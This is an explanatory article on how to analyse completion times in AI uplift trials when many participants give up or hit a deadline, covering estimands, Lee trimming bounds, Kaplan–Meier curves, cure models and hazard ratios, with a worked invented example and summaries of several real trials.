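# Measuring AI uplift when many participants never finish the task

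## What it means not to finish, and why it matters for uplift

Uplift is the change in what people achieve, or how fast they achieve it, when they have an AI system to help them. Researchers usually measure it with a randomised controlled trial. They randomly assign participants to work with or without AI (the two groups are the arms of the trial), set both arms the same task and compare the results. When they measure speed, they compare completion times. If people take four hours on average without AI and three with it, AI has saved an hour, or a quarter of the time.

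That calculation needs a completion time for every participant, but in many trials a good share of them don't have one. They run out of time, give up, hand in something wrong, or have to leave. Evaluators who rate AI agents by the length of the tasks they can do have the same problem, because those lengths come from timed human attempts, some of which fail. How researchers choose to handle the missing times can determine whether a trial finds that AI helped.

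### Why researchers time people

For productivity, time is close to what the decision-maker wants to know. An employer considering an AI tool cares how many hours of work it saves, and hours convert into wages. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, list software development, legal services, customer service and academic research among the fields where researchers have run uplift trials. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) is a small recent example, in which five people tried to reproduce the computational results of 20 scientific papers, partly by hand and partly with an AI agent. It reports uplift in completion time and in recovery from blockers, the obstacles that halt a reproduction.

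Safety decisions depend instead on whether AI might enable a novice to carry out a dangerous procedure that they could not manage alone, or not soon enough. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with the researchers running them, seven concerned this kind of misuse, and such results increasingly inform decisions about deploying AI models. One reason is that simpler tests have stopped being informative. AI companies used to help rule out risk by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks. Models now beat experts on most of those benchmarks, as one organiser of a large laboratory trial wrote in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Someone therefore has to test what people can do with the models in practice.

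*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes that laboratory trial. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had AI and the internet, half had the internet alone, and fewer than 7% of each group completed the core sequence of tasks. The main comparison was the share of people who succeeded, but they also compared how long success took.

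Some researchers doubt that uplift can be measured cleanly, or that speed is a good way to measure it. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, call the notion poorly defined and hard to turn into a measurement, and would prefer a rich description of how AI changes people's work to a single statistical test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents how loosely organisations use the word. Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, apply it to any gain in human performance from AI, while OpenAI has applied it to gains from one model version to the next. The paper also warns that completion time may be a poor stand-in for things like the quality of someone's reasoning. These complaints are fair, but even researchers with an excellent reason to measure time still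 have to decide what to record for people who never finish.

There is little guidance on that point. The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* include tracking dropout separately in each arm and checking whether results survive a different handling of missing data, but none covers how to time an attempt that ended without success. The problem is also absent from the nine challenges that Paskov and colleagues drew from their interviews. One interviewee came close to raising it, complaining that model cards (the reports AI companies publish about their models) leave out basic facts about uplift studies: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" Readers need to know the deadline to understand what "did not finish" means.

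### Four ways of not finishing

A finisher is a participant who completes the task successfully before observation ends. Everyone else is a non-finisher, a group whose members have little else in common.

Some participants are still working at the deadline, the time when observation stops, which statisticians often write as τ (the Greek letter tau). Researchers know for certain only that the task takes these people longer than τ. If the deadline is eight hours, a participant might have needed eight hours and ten minutes, or forty hours, or might never have finished.

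Others give up. If a participant decides after three and a half hours that the task is beyond her, her record looks just like that of someone the researchers lost track of at that point. But her decision is informative, because she had seen the task and her own progress on it and judged that going on was not worth it.

A wrong answer is harder to classify because its meaning depends on the rules of the trial. Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts. Assessors who did not know which arm a sample came from checked it against a fixed standard (for cell culture, three rounds of regrowing the cells with enough of them alive each time). Participants whose samples fell short could try again, so a wrong answer only delayed them. Where the rules allow a single submission, a wrong answer ends the attempt, and the participant leaves believing she has finished. The recorded time is then the time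 to submission, not to success. Researchers cannot always tell the two apart. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* had no ground truth for a correct reproduction and so could not assess whether the outcomes were right, which means its completion times would not distinguish a fast correct reproduction from a fast wrong one.

Some people leave for outside reasons, such as a sick child, a fire alarm or a network failure. Such an exit is weak evidence of how long the person would have needed.

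In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a participant left because of the task or for an unrelated reason. Someone who leaves for a dentist's appointment may have been more willing to go because they had been stuck for an hour. Medical statisticians face the same difficulty. In *Estimating treatment effects with competing intercurrent events in randomized controlled trials*, Lu, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined two trials of a lupus drug in which 429 of 1,535 patients had some event that left their outcome at week 52 unobserved. The researchers read the clinical sites' comments by hand and split the events into those related to treatment, such as stopping because the drug did not work, and those unrelated to it, such as moving house. Where a patient had withdrawn without a clear reason, they assumed the worse case and classified the withdrawal as treatment-related. Even when the events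 are classified correctly, we can't observe what would have happened without the first one, so we can't know whether a participant sent home by a fire alarm at hour three might have given up at hour four.

Few uplift trials distinguish between non-finishers this carefully. In the laboratory trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or attended fewer than 35 of the 39 sessions. Hong and colleagues counted all 25 as non-completers in the main analysis, whatever the reason.

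### Events, censored times and hazards

In statistics, the "event" is the outcome whose timing is being studied, here successful completion of the task. A time is "censored" when we know only that the attempt lasted at least that long without success. For example, someone still working at an eight-hour deadline has a censored time of "more than eight hours".

The unfinished curve, S(t), is the share of participants who have not finished by time t. Statisticians call it the survival function because in medical studies the event being timed was often death. It starts at 1 and steps down each time somebody finishes. If 100 people start and 30 have finished by hour three, S(3) is 0.7.

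The hazard is the rate at which the event happens at a given moment among those to whom it has not yet happened. If 70 people are unfinished at the start of the fourth hour and 7 of them finish during it, the hazard in that hour is about 0.1 per hour. The two quantities carry the same information in different forms. A hazard that stayed at 0.1 per hour throughout would give

S(t) = e^(−0.1t),

so that S(8) is about 0.45, and 45% of people would still be unfinished after eight hours.

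Everybody dies eventually, so a survival curve for deaths reaches zero if researchers wait long enough. The curve for unfinished tasks, S(t), may level off above zero, because some people would never complete the task however long they had. These people have no completion time to record. The average completion time equals the total area under S(t), so if the curve levels off at 0.2, the average is infinite.

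Giving up also complicates the hazard. A person who gave up at hour three still hasn't finished at hour five, so S(5) includes her. Statisticians differ on whether to count her among the people who might finish during the sixth hour, and their choices produce different hazards.

### Deciding what to estimate

An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, and its definition includes how to handle events such as dropping out. "The average time saved by AI" is not yet an estimand because it doesn't specify whose time is measured, up to what deadline, or how to count people who quit.

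Drug regulators formalized the idea in a guideline called E9(R1). The International Council for Harmonisation, which aligns drug rules across countries, endorsed it in November 2019. The European Medicines Agency published it as *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical trials* (2020), and the US Food and Drug Administration issued the same text as a nonbinding recommendation, *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). Under the guideline, researchers settle the question first, then the estimand, then the statistical method. They have to state the treatments they are comparing, the population, the outcome they measure for each person, and the summary they use to compare the arms.

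They also have to deal with intercurrent events, which happen after treatment starts and affect what the outcome means or whether it exists. The guideline sets out five strategies for handling these events, which carry over to timed tasks as follows.

- Treatment policy: use the outcome as it turned out, whether or not the event happened. A participant in the AI arm who switches the assistant off after an hour and finishes by hand at hour six counts as an AI-arm finish at six hours.
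- Hypothetical: estimate the outcome in a world where the event did not happen. When a laptop breaks at hour three, the analyst estimates when its owner would have finished on a working one.
- Composite variable: make the event part of the outcome. Giving up counts as failing the task.
- While on treatment: use only what happened before the event. A participant who fixes three of five bugs and quits at hour two contributes three bugs in two hours.
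- Principal stratum: compare the arms only among people who would, or would not, have the event under a given assignment. An example is the people who would stick with the task to the end whether or not they had AI.

Nobody can directly identify the members of a principal stratum, because each participant works in only one arm. EMA distinguishes the principal stratum strategy from simply comparing the participants who had the event in each arm. Those two groups may contain different kinds of people.

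Treatment policy has a limit too, because it cannot handle a terminal event such as death, after which there is nothing left to measure. Giving up likewise leaves no completion time, but we still know that the participant did not complete the task by the deadline. For this reason, Hong and colleagues, who built their analysis plan around E9(R1), used two strategies. They used treatment policy for the share of people who completed the tasks, so anyone who quit counted as a failure. For the time to completion, they used a hypothetical strategy and entered the people who left as censored times, which treats them as people who might yet have succeeded.

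The hypothetical strategy needs the most careful wording. "If she had not given up" could mean that the researchers paid her more, that they allowed a night's sleep, or that she was a more stubborn person, and each implies a different completion time. EMA makes a similar point about patients who stop a drug because of its side effects, that how they would have done if they had continued is not well defined until someone specifies the conditions under which they would have continued.

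Under E9(R1), running into the deadline and withdrawing from the study are missing data, not intercurrent events in themselves. The distinction works well in a drug trial, where a patient can stop taking the pills and still turn up for the week-52 measurement. In a timed task, participants usually stop working and stop producing data at the same moment, so analysts have to classify these cases by the reason for stopping. Lu and colleagues offer a workable model, which applies the composite strategy to treatment-related events and the hypothetical strategy to unrelated ones. In an uplift study, this would mean counting a participant who gives up as having failed, and estimating what a participant sent home by a fire alarm would have done if she had stayed.

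### An invented trial with ten people per arm

Suppose 20 people attempt the same programming task with an eight-hour deadline. Ten work unaided (the control arm) and ten use an AI assistant. In this simplified, invented example, nobody submits a wrong answer or leaves for outside reasons, so everyone who doesn't finish has either given up or is still working at the deadline.

| What happened | Control arm (10 people) | AI arm (10 people) |
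|---|---|---|
| Finished, at hour | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Gave up, at hour | 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Still working at hour 8 | 3 people | 3 people |

The four fastest finishers in each arm took the same times. The AI arm has two more slow finishers and two fewer people who gave up, and the same number of people ran out of time in each arm. An analyst could defensibly conclude that AI slowed people down, made almost no difference, or helped, depending on how they treat the ten participants who have no completion time.

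## The view that only finishers should be timed

The simplest way to deal with people who have no completion time is to leave them out. The analyst compares the average times of those who finished in each arm and reports the share who finished separately. Usability researchers, who time people as they use software, generally consider this good practice.

### The case for leaving non-finishers out

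Timing only finishers produces a number that anyone can understand, and it uses only times from completed tasks. To include a participant who quit at hour three, an analyst has to guess when that participant would have finished or enter a figure that isn't a completion time, such as the eight-hour deadline.

Quitting times can also be poor evidence about the task. METR bases its estimates of benchmark task length only on successful human attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives as one reason that many failures seemed to come from boredom, missing expertise or a pay scheme that rewarded giving up early. If a freelancer drops a task after 20 minutes because another one pays better, we learn very little about how long the first task takes.

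Sometimes the average over finishers is very close to what the decision-maker wants. If a firm's staff complete 99% of their tasks with or without AI, the unfinished 1% would have to be extremely unusual to change the result.

### Averaging skewed times

Anyone who times only finishers still has to choose which average to use. Completion times usually have a long right tail, because nobody can take less than zero hours but a few people take several times as long as everyone else. Suppose four people finish in 2, 3, 4 and 20 hours. Their ordinary mean is 7.25 hours, which isn't close to any of the four times.

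The geometric mean reduces the pull of the slow ones. To get it, multiply the n times together and take the nth root, or equivalently average their logarithms and convert back:

geometric mean = (t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)^(1/n)

The geometric mean for these four people is about 4.7 hours. The median is another common choice, but it does worse in small samples. In simulations on data from 61 large-sample usability tasks, Sauro and Lewis found that the geometric mean estimated the centre of the population with 13% less error and 22% less bias than the sample median. Geometric means also suit uplift studies because they are naturally compared as a ratio, as in "AI cut the time by a quarter".

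### Why finishers in the two arms may not be comparable

In the ten-per-arm example, the control finishers took 2, 3, 4 and 5 hours, an average of 3.5. The AI finishers took 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 hours, an average of 4.5, so AI appears to have slowed people by an hour. The geometric means are 3.3 and 4.1 hours, which makes AI users look 25% slower. Changing the type of average doesn't fix the problem, because both types include only the people who finished.

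The AI arm's average completion time is higher only because two more people finished, at hours six and seven, while no one in the control arm finished after hour five. If those two had failed, the averages would have been equal. A tool can therefore score better on this measure by helping fewer people finish, and a tool that made slow workers quit would appear to save time.

Randomisation doesn't protect against this. It makes the ten people who start in one arm comparable, on average, with the ten who start in the other, but it doesn't make the four who finish in one arm comparable with the six who finish in the other. *Bounds On Treatment Effects On Transitions* (Vikström, Ridder and Weidner, 2017) makes the general point about durations that, once the arms start losing people at different rates, random assignment guarantees comparability only at the start.

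Comparing only finishers creates a problem that economists also face in studies of job training. In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, Lee (2009) examined whether the Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people, raised hourly wages. Only people with jobs have an hourly wage, and the programme itself affected who had a job. Comparing the wages of employed trainees and employed non-trainees would therefore have mixed the programme's effect on wages with its effect on who was employed.

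### People who would finish either way

A more careful version of the finisher-only view uses the principal stratum strategy. It draws on a 2002 proposal by the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin to classify participants by what would happen to them under each treatment. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, applied this approach to trials that measure quality of life when some patients die.

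*Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* divides patients into four groups: always-survivors, protected, harmed and never-survivors. The equivalent groups for a timed task are:

| Type of participant | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Always-finisher | Finishes | Finishes |
| Helped | Does not finish | Finishes |
| Hindered | Finishes | Does not finish |
| Never-finisher | Does not finish | Does not finish |

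"The time AI saved" has a plain meaning only for always-finishers, because only they have a completion time both with and without AI. For someone in the helped group, the benefit of AI is that she finished at all. A defender of timing only finishers can therefore say that the goal was always to measure AI's effect on always-finishers, and that the raw comparison is a rough attempt to estimate it.

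The main objection is that the effect on always-finishers is a poor guide to decisions. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* repeats a criticism by Stensrud and Dukes that principal strata, such as always-finishers, can't be observed when someone has to choose a treatment, and it favours studying the effect on everyone who was randomised. An employer deciding whether to buy an AI tool has this problem, since she can't tell which of her staff would finish with or without it and has to buy it for all of them. The objection has less force for a researcher trying to learn how AI helps. Lee wanted to separate higher wages from higher employment for a similar reason.

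### Trimming bounds

Although nobody can identify the always-finishers, researchers can put limits on AI's effect on them. Lee's method requires random assignment and the assumption that the treatment affects finishing in only one direction. Here that means AI stops nobody from finishing, so the hindered group is empty.

Under that assumption, everyone who finishes without AI would also have finished with it. All the control finishers are then always-finishers, and they make up 40% of the control arm. Because of random assignment, always-finishers should make up about 40% of the AI arm too. But 60% of the AI arm finished, so the other 20 points must be people whom AI helped over the line. As a share of the AI finishers, the helped group is

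p = (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 1/3,

or two of the six. The data don't reveal which two, so the analyst tries both extremes.

- If the helped pair were the slowest, at hours 6 and 7, the remaining four took 2, 3, 4 and 5 hours, an average of 3.5. The effect on always-finishers is 3.5 − 3.5 = 0.
- If the helped pair were the fastest, at hours 2 and 3, the remaining four took 4, 5, 6 and 7 hours, an average of 5.5. The effect is 5.5 − 3.5 = +2 hours.

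Any other pair gives a value in between, so the effect lies between zero and two extra hours. Lee proved that these bounds are sharp, meaning that no tighter interval follows from the same data and assumptions. Even at the lower bound, AI saved always-finishers no time. Two more people finished with AI, which is a separate benefit. But with only ten people per arm, chance could easily explain the whole difference in finishing rates, and a real analysis would add a margin for sampling error to both bounds.

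The width of the bounds depends mostly on how far the finishing rates differ. In the Job Corps data, four years after random assignment, about 61% of the programme group and 57% of the control group had a wage to measure. Lee trimmed only 6.8% of the employed trainees, and the bounds on the wage effect ran from about −2% to +9%. An older method, which fills in every missing wage with the highest or lowest plausible value, gave bounds of −0.75 to +0.80 in log wages on the same data, too wide to be much use.

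Information collected before the trial can narrow the bounds further. Suppose everyone in the ten-per-arm example had taken a coding test beforehand, and each arm had the same number of high scorers. Suppose also that everyone who finished by hour five was a high scorer, while the two who finished at hours six and seven were low scorers. High scorers then finished at the same rate in both arms, so none of them need to be trimmed. No low scorer finished without AI, so none of them are always-finishers. The bounds therefore shrink to a single value, zero.

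### If AI stops some people from finishing

The assumption that AI hinders nobody is convenient but sometimes doubtful. A participant might follow a wrong suggestion for two hours, or lose an afternoon to a tool that keeps crashing. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains that the assumption requires everybody to respond in the same direction. It can therefore fail even if AI raises the finishing rate on average.

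A trial by the design-software company Figma shows how this view could fail. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) gave 50 product designers and 50 product managers three design tasks, with or without Figma Make, a tool that builds designs from written prompts. Among the professional designers, those with the tool were 7 percentage points less likely to complete the first task and 11 points less likely to complete the second. Neither drop was statistically significant. But some participants had random rendering failures and had to prompt the tool again before it produced an editable design, so the tool could plausibly have hindered them.

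Lee calls the assumption that AI keeps nobody from finishing fundamentally untestable from outcomes alone. When finishing rates are equal, researchers can partly check it by comparing the finishers' backgrounds in the two arms. These should be similar if the assumption holds, so a clear difference would be a warning.

Analysts can sometimes do without the assumption. Lee describes an approach by Zhang and Rubin that works when the two arms' finishing rates add up to more than 100%. In the ten-per-arm example, they add up to exactly 100%. Four in ten people finish without AI and four in ten fail with it, and these might be the same people. There might then be no always-finishers, so the approach can't give bounds. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (Okamoto, 2023) replaces the strict assumption with a looser, probabilistic one and regains some precision by restricting the shape of the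 outcome distribution.

### Three trials that timed finishers

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known trial of this kind, now mainly of historical interest. In 2022, the researchers hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript and randomly assigned 45 of them to use GitHub Copilot, an early AI programming assistant. They measured completion time from the creation of a programmer's copy of the files to the first submission that passed all 12 automatic tests. Those who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

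Thirty-five people in each arm completed the task and a survey, which is 78% of the Copilot arm and 70% of the control arm. Peng and colleagues estimated the difference in success rates at 7 percentage points, with an interval from −11 to +25. The pay scheme gave slow workers a reason to leave. Finishing within half an hour earned $160, finishing after two and a half hours earned $20, and failing earned less. The control arm's average time fell in the $20 band.

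Selection probably doesn't overturn the result, though. If Copilot stopped nobody from finishing, the trimming share is about (78 − 70) / 78, or 10% of the Copilot finishers. Even in the worst case for Copilot, where these were the fastest finishers and took no time at all, the remaining 90% would have averaged 71 / 0.9, or 79 minutes, about half the control figure. With a success gap of 25 points, the top of the interval, the same calculation gives about 105 minutes. The apparent saving also remained when Peng and colleagues dropped the four slowest finishers, who were all in the control arm and took over 300 minutes each.

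*SKILLLENS* (Yan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller study, in which 20 people had 40 minutes to diagnose and revise a faulty "skill", a reusable package of instructions for an AI agent. Half used SkillLens, an interactive system for comparing versions of a skill, and half used ordinary tables, raw records and a chat-based assistant. Both groups had AI, so the study compares two ways of working with it. Nine of the ten people in each group finished, in a median of 26 minutes with SkillLens and 32 minutes without. Yan and colleagues warn that these times exclude the two incomplete attempts, that readers should interpret them together with the completion counts, and that they do not establish a statistically significant difference.

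Timing only finishers is easiest to defend when both groups finish at the same rate. If SkillLens kept nobody from finishing, the comparison is fair without dropping anyone. Without that assumption, at most one of the nine finishers in each group could be someone who would have failed in the other. Finishers took an average of 24.7 minutes with SkillLens (range 16 to 34) and 32.2 minutes in the other group (range 26 to 40). Dropping either the fastest or the slowest finisher from each group leaves SkillLens ahead by 5.4 to 9.4 minutes, depending on who is dropped. The small sample is a bigger worry here than the exclusion of non-finishers.

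The Figma trial is a harder case. Stewart and colleagues report that participants who completed the tasks took about 20% less time with the tool. But on the most difficult task, the tool also raised product managers' completion rate by 38 percentage points. Since 56% of them completed it overall, the rates were roughly 37% without the tool and 75% with it, and an analyst would have to trim about half of the finishers who had the tool. If the times were roughly bell-shaped, with the 9-minute standard deviation reported for all the product managers who finished, trimming the fastest or slowest half would move the average by about 7 minutes. The reported saving on that task was 15 minutes, so the saving for people who would finish with or without the tool could be anything from 8 to 22 minutes. Stewart and colleagues list this among their limitations and advise readers to interpret the time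 reduction alongside the completion results.

### Modelling whether people finish and how fast

Reporting a completion rate next to an average time is a simple version of a two-part model, which separately estimates the chance of finishing and the time taken by those who finish. In the ten-per-arm example, the completion rate is 20 percentage points higher with AI, but the average time among finishers is an hour longer.

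Splitting the result this way is clearer than a single average, but the second part has the same selection problem as before. *Logs with zeros?* (2022) shows that the effect it estimates is the sum of a causal effect and a selection term. For the example, if AI hinders nobody, the sum is

gap between finishers = effect on always-finishers + p × (average AI time of the helped − average AI time of always-finishers).

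If the helped pair were the slowest two, the difference is 0 + 1/3 × (6.5 − 3.5) = 1 hour, all of it due to selection. If they were the fastest two, it is 2 + 1/3 × (2.5 − 5.5) = 1 hour, because selection offsets half of a real two-hour slowdown. The data fit both cases equally well. *Logs with zeros?* suggests reporting Lee's bounds alongside the change in the completion rate.

Two-part models also lump together people who would never finish and people who needed another half an hour. Cure models try to separate them. The name comes from medicine, where some patients relapse and others are cured and never will. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, describe the standard form, which for a timed task becomes

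S(t) = c + (1 − c) × S_u(t).

Here c is the share of people who would never finish, and S_u(t) is the fraction of the rest who have not finished by time t, which eventually falls to zero. The analyst fits both to the data, so the estimated effect of AI can be a lower c, faster completion among the eventual finishers, or both.

This approach works for an uplift study only if observation lasts long enough for practically all the eventual finishers to finish. In the AI arm of the example, 40% are unfinished at hour eight: one person who gave up and three still working. If none of the four would ever finish, then c, the share who never finish, is 0.4, and eventual finishers average 4.5 hours. If the three still working would all finish later, c is 0.1, and eventual finishers average at least 5.7 hours. In that case a third of the eventual finishers are still working at hour eight, so the curve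 is at the same height, 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4. Both cases produce identical data up to the deadline, so no fitting method can distinguish them without an assumption about the shape of the curve.

Medical experience suggests that this is a practical danger. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite a reanalysis of six cancer trials, each at an earlier and a later follow-up. The early cure-model estimates of average survival sometimes differed meaningfully from the later ones, in no predictable direction. Analysts usually check for a flat stretch at the end of the curve, but *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that judging this by eye can lead them to overestimate the share who are cured. In the example, nobody in the control arm finished after hour five, but only three people were still working by then, so the flat stretch is weak evidence that follow-up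 was long enough.

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues also recommend dividing S_u(τ), the estimated share of eventual finishers still working at the end, by S(τ), the share of all participants who have not finished. A ratio above 0.05 suggests that observation stopped too early. If the three people still working in the AI arm would have finished later, the ratio is 0.33 / 0.4, or about 0.8. Uplift trials with deadlines of minutes or hours will often have this problem. In the SkillLens study, the slowest finisher in the comparison group took 40 minutes, exactly the time limit.

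## The view that an unfinished attempt is a censored time

If a participant works for six hours without finishing, we know that the task takes her more than six hours. An analyst who times only finishers discards that information. The analyst can instead enter her attempt as a censored time, so that it counts for the six hours it lasted. Medical researchers have long used this method for patients who leave a study early.

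### What dropping unfinished attempts can do to an estimate

Leaving out unfinished attempts also biases the estimate, because slow attempts are the most likely to be unfinished when observation stops. *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (Kaplan and Meier, 1958) gives an extreme example in which engineers test 100 items for two years and another 1,000 for one year. In the first batch, 70 fail in the first year and 15 in the second, so 15 last the full two years. In the second batch, 750 fail and 250 are still working when the test ends.

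An engineer who drops the 250 items because their lifetimes are unknown is left with 835 failures and 15 survivors, and would estimate that fewer than 2% of items last two years. Kaplan and Meier call this "an absurd result", since 15% of the first batch lasted that long.

They split the question by year instead. All 1,100 items give information about the first year, which 280 of them (25.5%) survived. Only the first batch gives information about the second year, which 15 of its 30 remaining items survived. Multiplying 25.5% by a half gives an estimate of 12.7% surviving both years. The other 250 first-year survivors count only for the year in which the engineers watched them.

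### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

The estimator that now bears their names repeats this step every time somebody finishes. For a timed task, the estimated share of people still unfinished at time t is

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all finishing times up to t,

where n is the number of people still working just before a finishing time and d is the number who finish at it. When someone gives up, S(t) stays where it is, but n is smaller from then on, so the next finish lowers the curve by more.

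In the control arm of the ten-per-arm example, ten people are working when the first one finishes at hour two, so S falls to 9/10. One person gives up at hour 2.5. That leaves eight people working when the next one finishes at hour three, and S falls to 9/10 × 7/8, or 0.788. After two more people give up and two more finish,

S(8) = 9/10 × 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 = 0.492.

In the AI arm, nobody gives up until hour 5.5, and

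S(8) = 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.36.

| Hour | Control: still working just before | Control: S(t) | AI: still working just before | AI: S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.900 | 10 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.788 | 9 | 0.800 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.656 | 8 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.492 | 7 | 0.600 |
| 6 | 3 (nobody finishes) | 0.492 | 5 | 0.480 |
| 7 | 3 (nobody finishes) | 0.492 | 4 | 0.360 |

The estimated shares finishing within eight hours are therefore 51% without AI and 64% with it. In the trial, 40% and 60% finished. The estimated advantage with AI is 13 percentage points instead of 20.

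### Why the estimates exceed what happened

The encyclopedia article *Kaplan–Meier Estimator* describes a procedure by the statistician Bradley Efron that shows where the extra finishers come from. Each of the ten control participants starts with a weight of one. When someone gives up, the procedure divides her weight equally among everyone still working. For example, the person who gave up at hour 2.5 passes an eighth of her weight to each of the eight others. By the end, the participant who finished at hour five has a weight of 1.64, and the four finishers together have 5.08 out of ten, which is the 51%.

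The analyst assumes that each person who gave up was as likely to finish as those still working at that moment. For the three control participants who quit, this implies chances of 45%, 38% and 25% of finishing by hour eight, which add up to 1.08 extra finishers. The one person who quit in the AI arm is given a 40% chance. The calculation adds more finishers to the control arm because more of its members gave up.

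This is the assumption of independent censoring, which *Treatment Effect Estimation in Causal Survival Analysis* (Voinot, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes as people censored at a given time being representative of everyone still at risk then. It is a strong assumption to make about someone who quit because she was stuck, and Kaplan and Meier showed that it can't be tested from the recorded times alone.

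The estimates are also imprecise because each arm has only ten people. A standard 95% interval for small samples runs from 22% to 87% for the control arm's finishing share and from 35% to 91% for the AI arm's. These intervals cover only sampling error, so they don't account for any error in the assumption about people who quit.

### Medians, and when there isn't one

The estimated median is the first time at which S(t) falls to one half or below. This is hour five in the control arm (S = 0.492) and hour six in the AI arm (S = 0.48). By this measure, AI made people an hour slower, even though the estimated share finishing by the deadline is higher with AI.

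Both results come from the same two curves, which cross at hour six. Between hours three and six a larger estimated share of the control arm has finished, and from hour six onwards the AI arm is ahead. The median compares the curves only where they reach 50%. The estimated share who have finished reaches 25% at hour four in both arms. It reaches 60% at hour seven in the AI arm, but the control arm doesn't get there by the deadline.

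The control median is also fragile. Only four of the ten control participants finished, so the arm has a median only because the analyst censored the people who gave up. If the person who quit at hour 4.5 had carried on without success until hour eight, five people would have been working just before the finish at hour five. S would then have stopped at 0.656 × 4/5, or 0.525, and the arm would have had no median because S never fell to 0.5.

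When a curve never falls to one half, an analyst can report only that the median lies beyond the deadline, if it exists. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, this happened for molecular cloning, virus production and RNA measurement, where fewer than a fifth of participants in either arm succeeded. For cell culture, the median time to success was about 45 days with the internet alone and 31 days with AI, but the confidence interval around the 45 days had no upper limit.

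An ordinary mean is harder still to estimate, because it also depends on the curve after the deadline. Kaplan and Meier wrote that if half of a sample dies within a day and the other half is still alive after 1,000 days, the researcher should report 50% survival at 1,000 days and make no claim about survival forever. Analysts who want an average usually estimate the restricted mean survival time, which is the mean when every time is capped at the deadline.

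### Comparing the whole curves

At each finishing time, the log-rank test compares the number of people in the AI arm who finish with the number expected if AI made no difference. Just before hour three, for example, 17 people are still working, nine of them with AI. Two people finish at that hour, so the expected number from the AI arm is 2 × 9/17, or 1.06, and the actual number is one. Over all six finishing times, the expected total for the AI arm is 5.67 and the actual total is six. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 83% of the time.

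The log-rank test uses the timing of each success, so it can detect a difference that the final success rates show less clearly. For cell culture, Hong and colleagues obtained a one-sided p-value of 0.012 from this test and 0.059 from comparing the shares of people who had succeeded by the end.

The hazard ratio puts a size on the difference. It is the rate at which people with AI finish, among those still working, divided by the same rate for people without AI. In most medical trials the event is death or relapse, so a ratio below one favours the treatment. Here the event is success, and a ratio above one favours AI. A rough estimate from the log-rank totals is

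(6 / 5.67) / (4 / 4.33) = 1.15,

which suggests that people with AI finish at a rate about 15% higher. So AI looks slightly faster on the hazard ratio and an hour slower on the median.

Analysts normally estimate the ratio with Cox regression, which assumes that the ratio stays the same throughout (the "proportional hazards" assumption). In the example, the ratio changes. At hour five, one of the four remaining control participants finishes, compared with one of the seven remaining AI users. After that, everyone who finishes has AI. Rufibach (2017), in *Treatment Effect Quantification for Time-to-event Endpoints*, warns that when the ratio changes over time, the results of both Cox regression and the log-rank test depend on when censoring happens. If the researchers had stopped the example just after hour five, with the same participants and the same tool, the rough ratio would have been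 0.79, and AI would have appeared to slow people down.

Voinot and colleagues left hazard ratios out of their review of methods, partly because of a selection problem that arises even in randomised trials. Suppose AI helps people of middling skill to finish early. Those still working at hour five will then be weaker, on average, in the AI arm than in the control arm. Comparing finishing rates at that point mixes the effect of AI with this difference in skill. The problem is similar to that of timing only finishers, but here the selection affects the people who haven't finished yet.

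### Reaching a deadline and deciding to quit

Six of the ten censored times in the example belong to people who were still working at hour eight, and four belong to people who gave up. The formula treats both groups the same way, although they require very different assumptions.

Researchers choose a common deadline before anyone starts, so it can't depend on how a particular participant is getting on. If nobody leaves before the deadline, the fractions in the formula cancel and S(t) is the share of people who haven't finished by time t. The researchers don't learn what would have happened after the deadline, but they can describe what happened up to it without assuming anything about participants' prospects. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this design. It counts the steps until an agent makes a "claim", which ends the episode, and censors every run that reaches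 step 20 without one. EMA uses the term "administrative censoring" for censoring that occurs because a trial has ended.

Deadlines that differ between participants can be equally harmless, as with Kaplan and Meier's two batches of items, if a person's deadline is unrelated to how long she would need. Kaplan and Meier give the example of a surgical technique that changes five years before researchers analyse the data, so that only patients with less than five years of follow-up have had the new operation. An uplift trial that recruits over many months could have a similar problem if the people who join late have both less time and a better AI model.

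A participant who gives up decides when to stop, usually based on how the task is going. In the control arm of the example, the whole increase from 40% to 51% comes from what the analyst assumes about three such participants.

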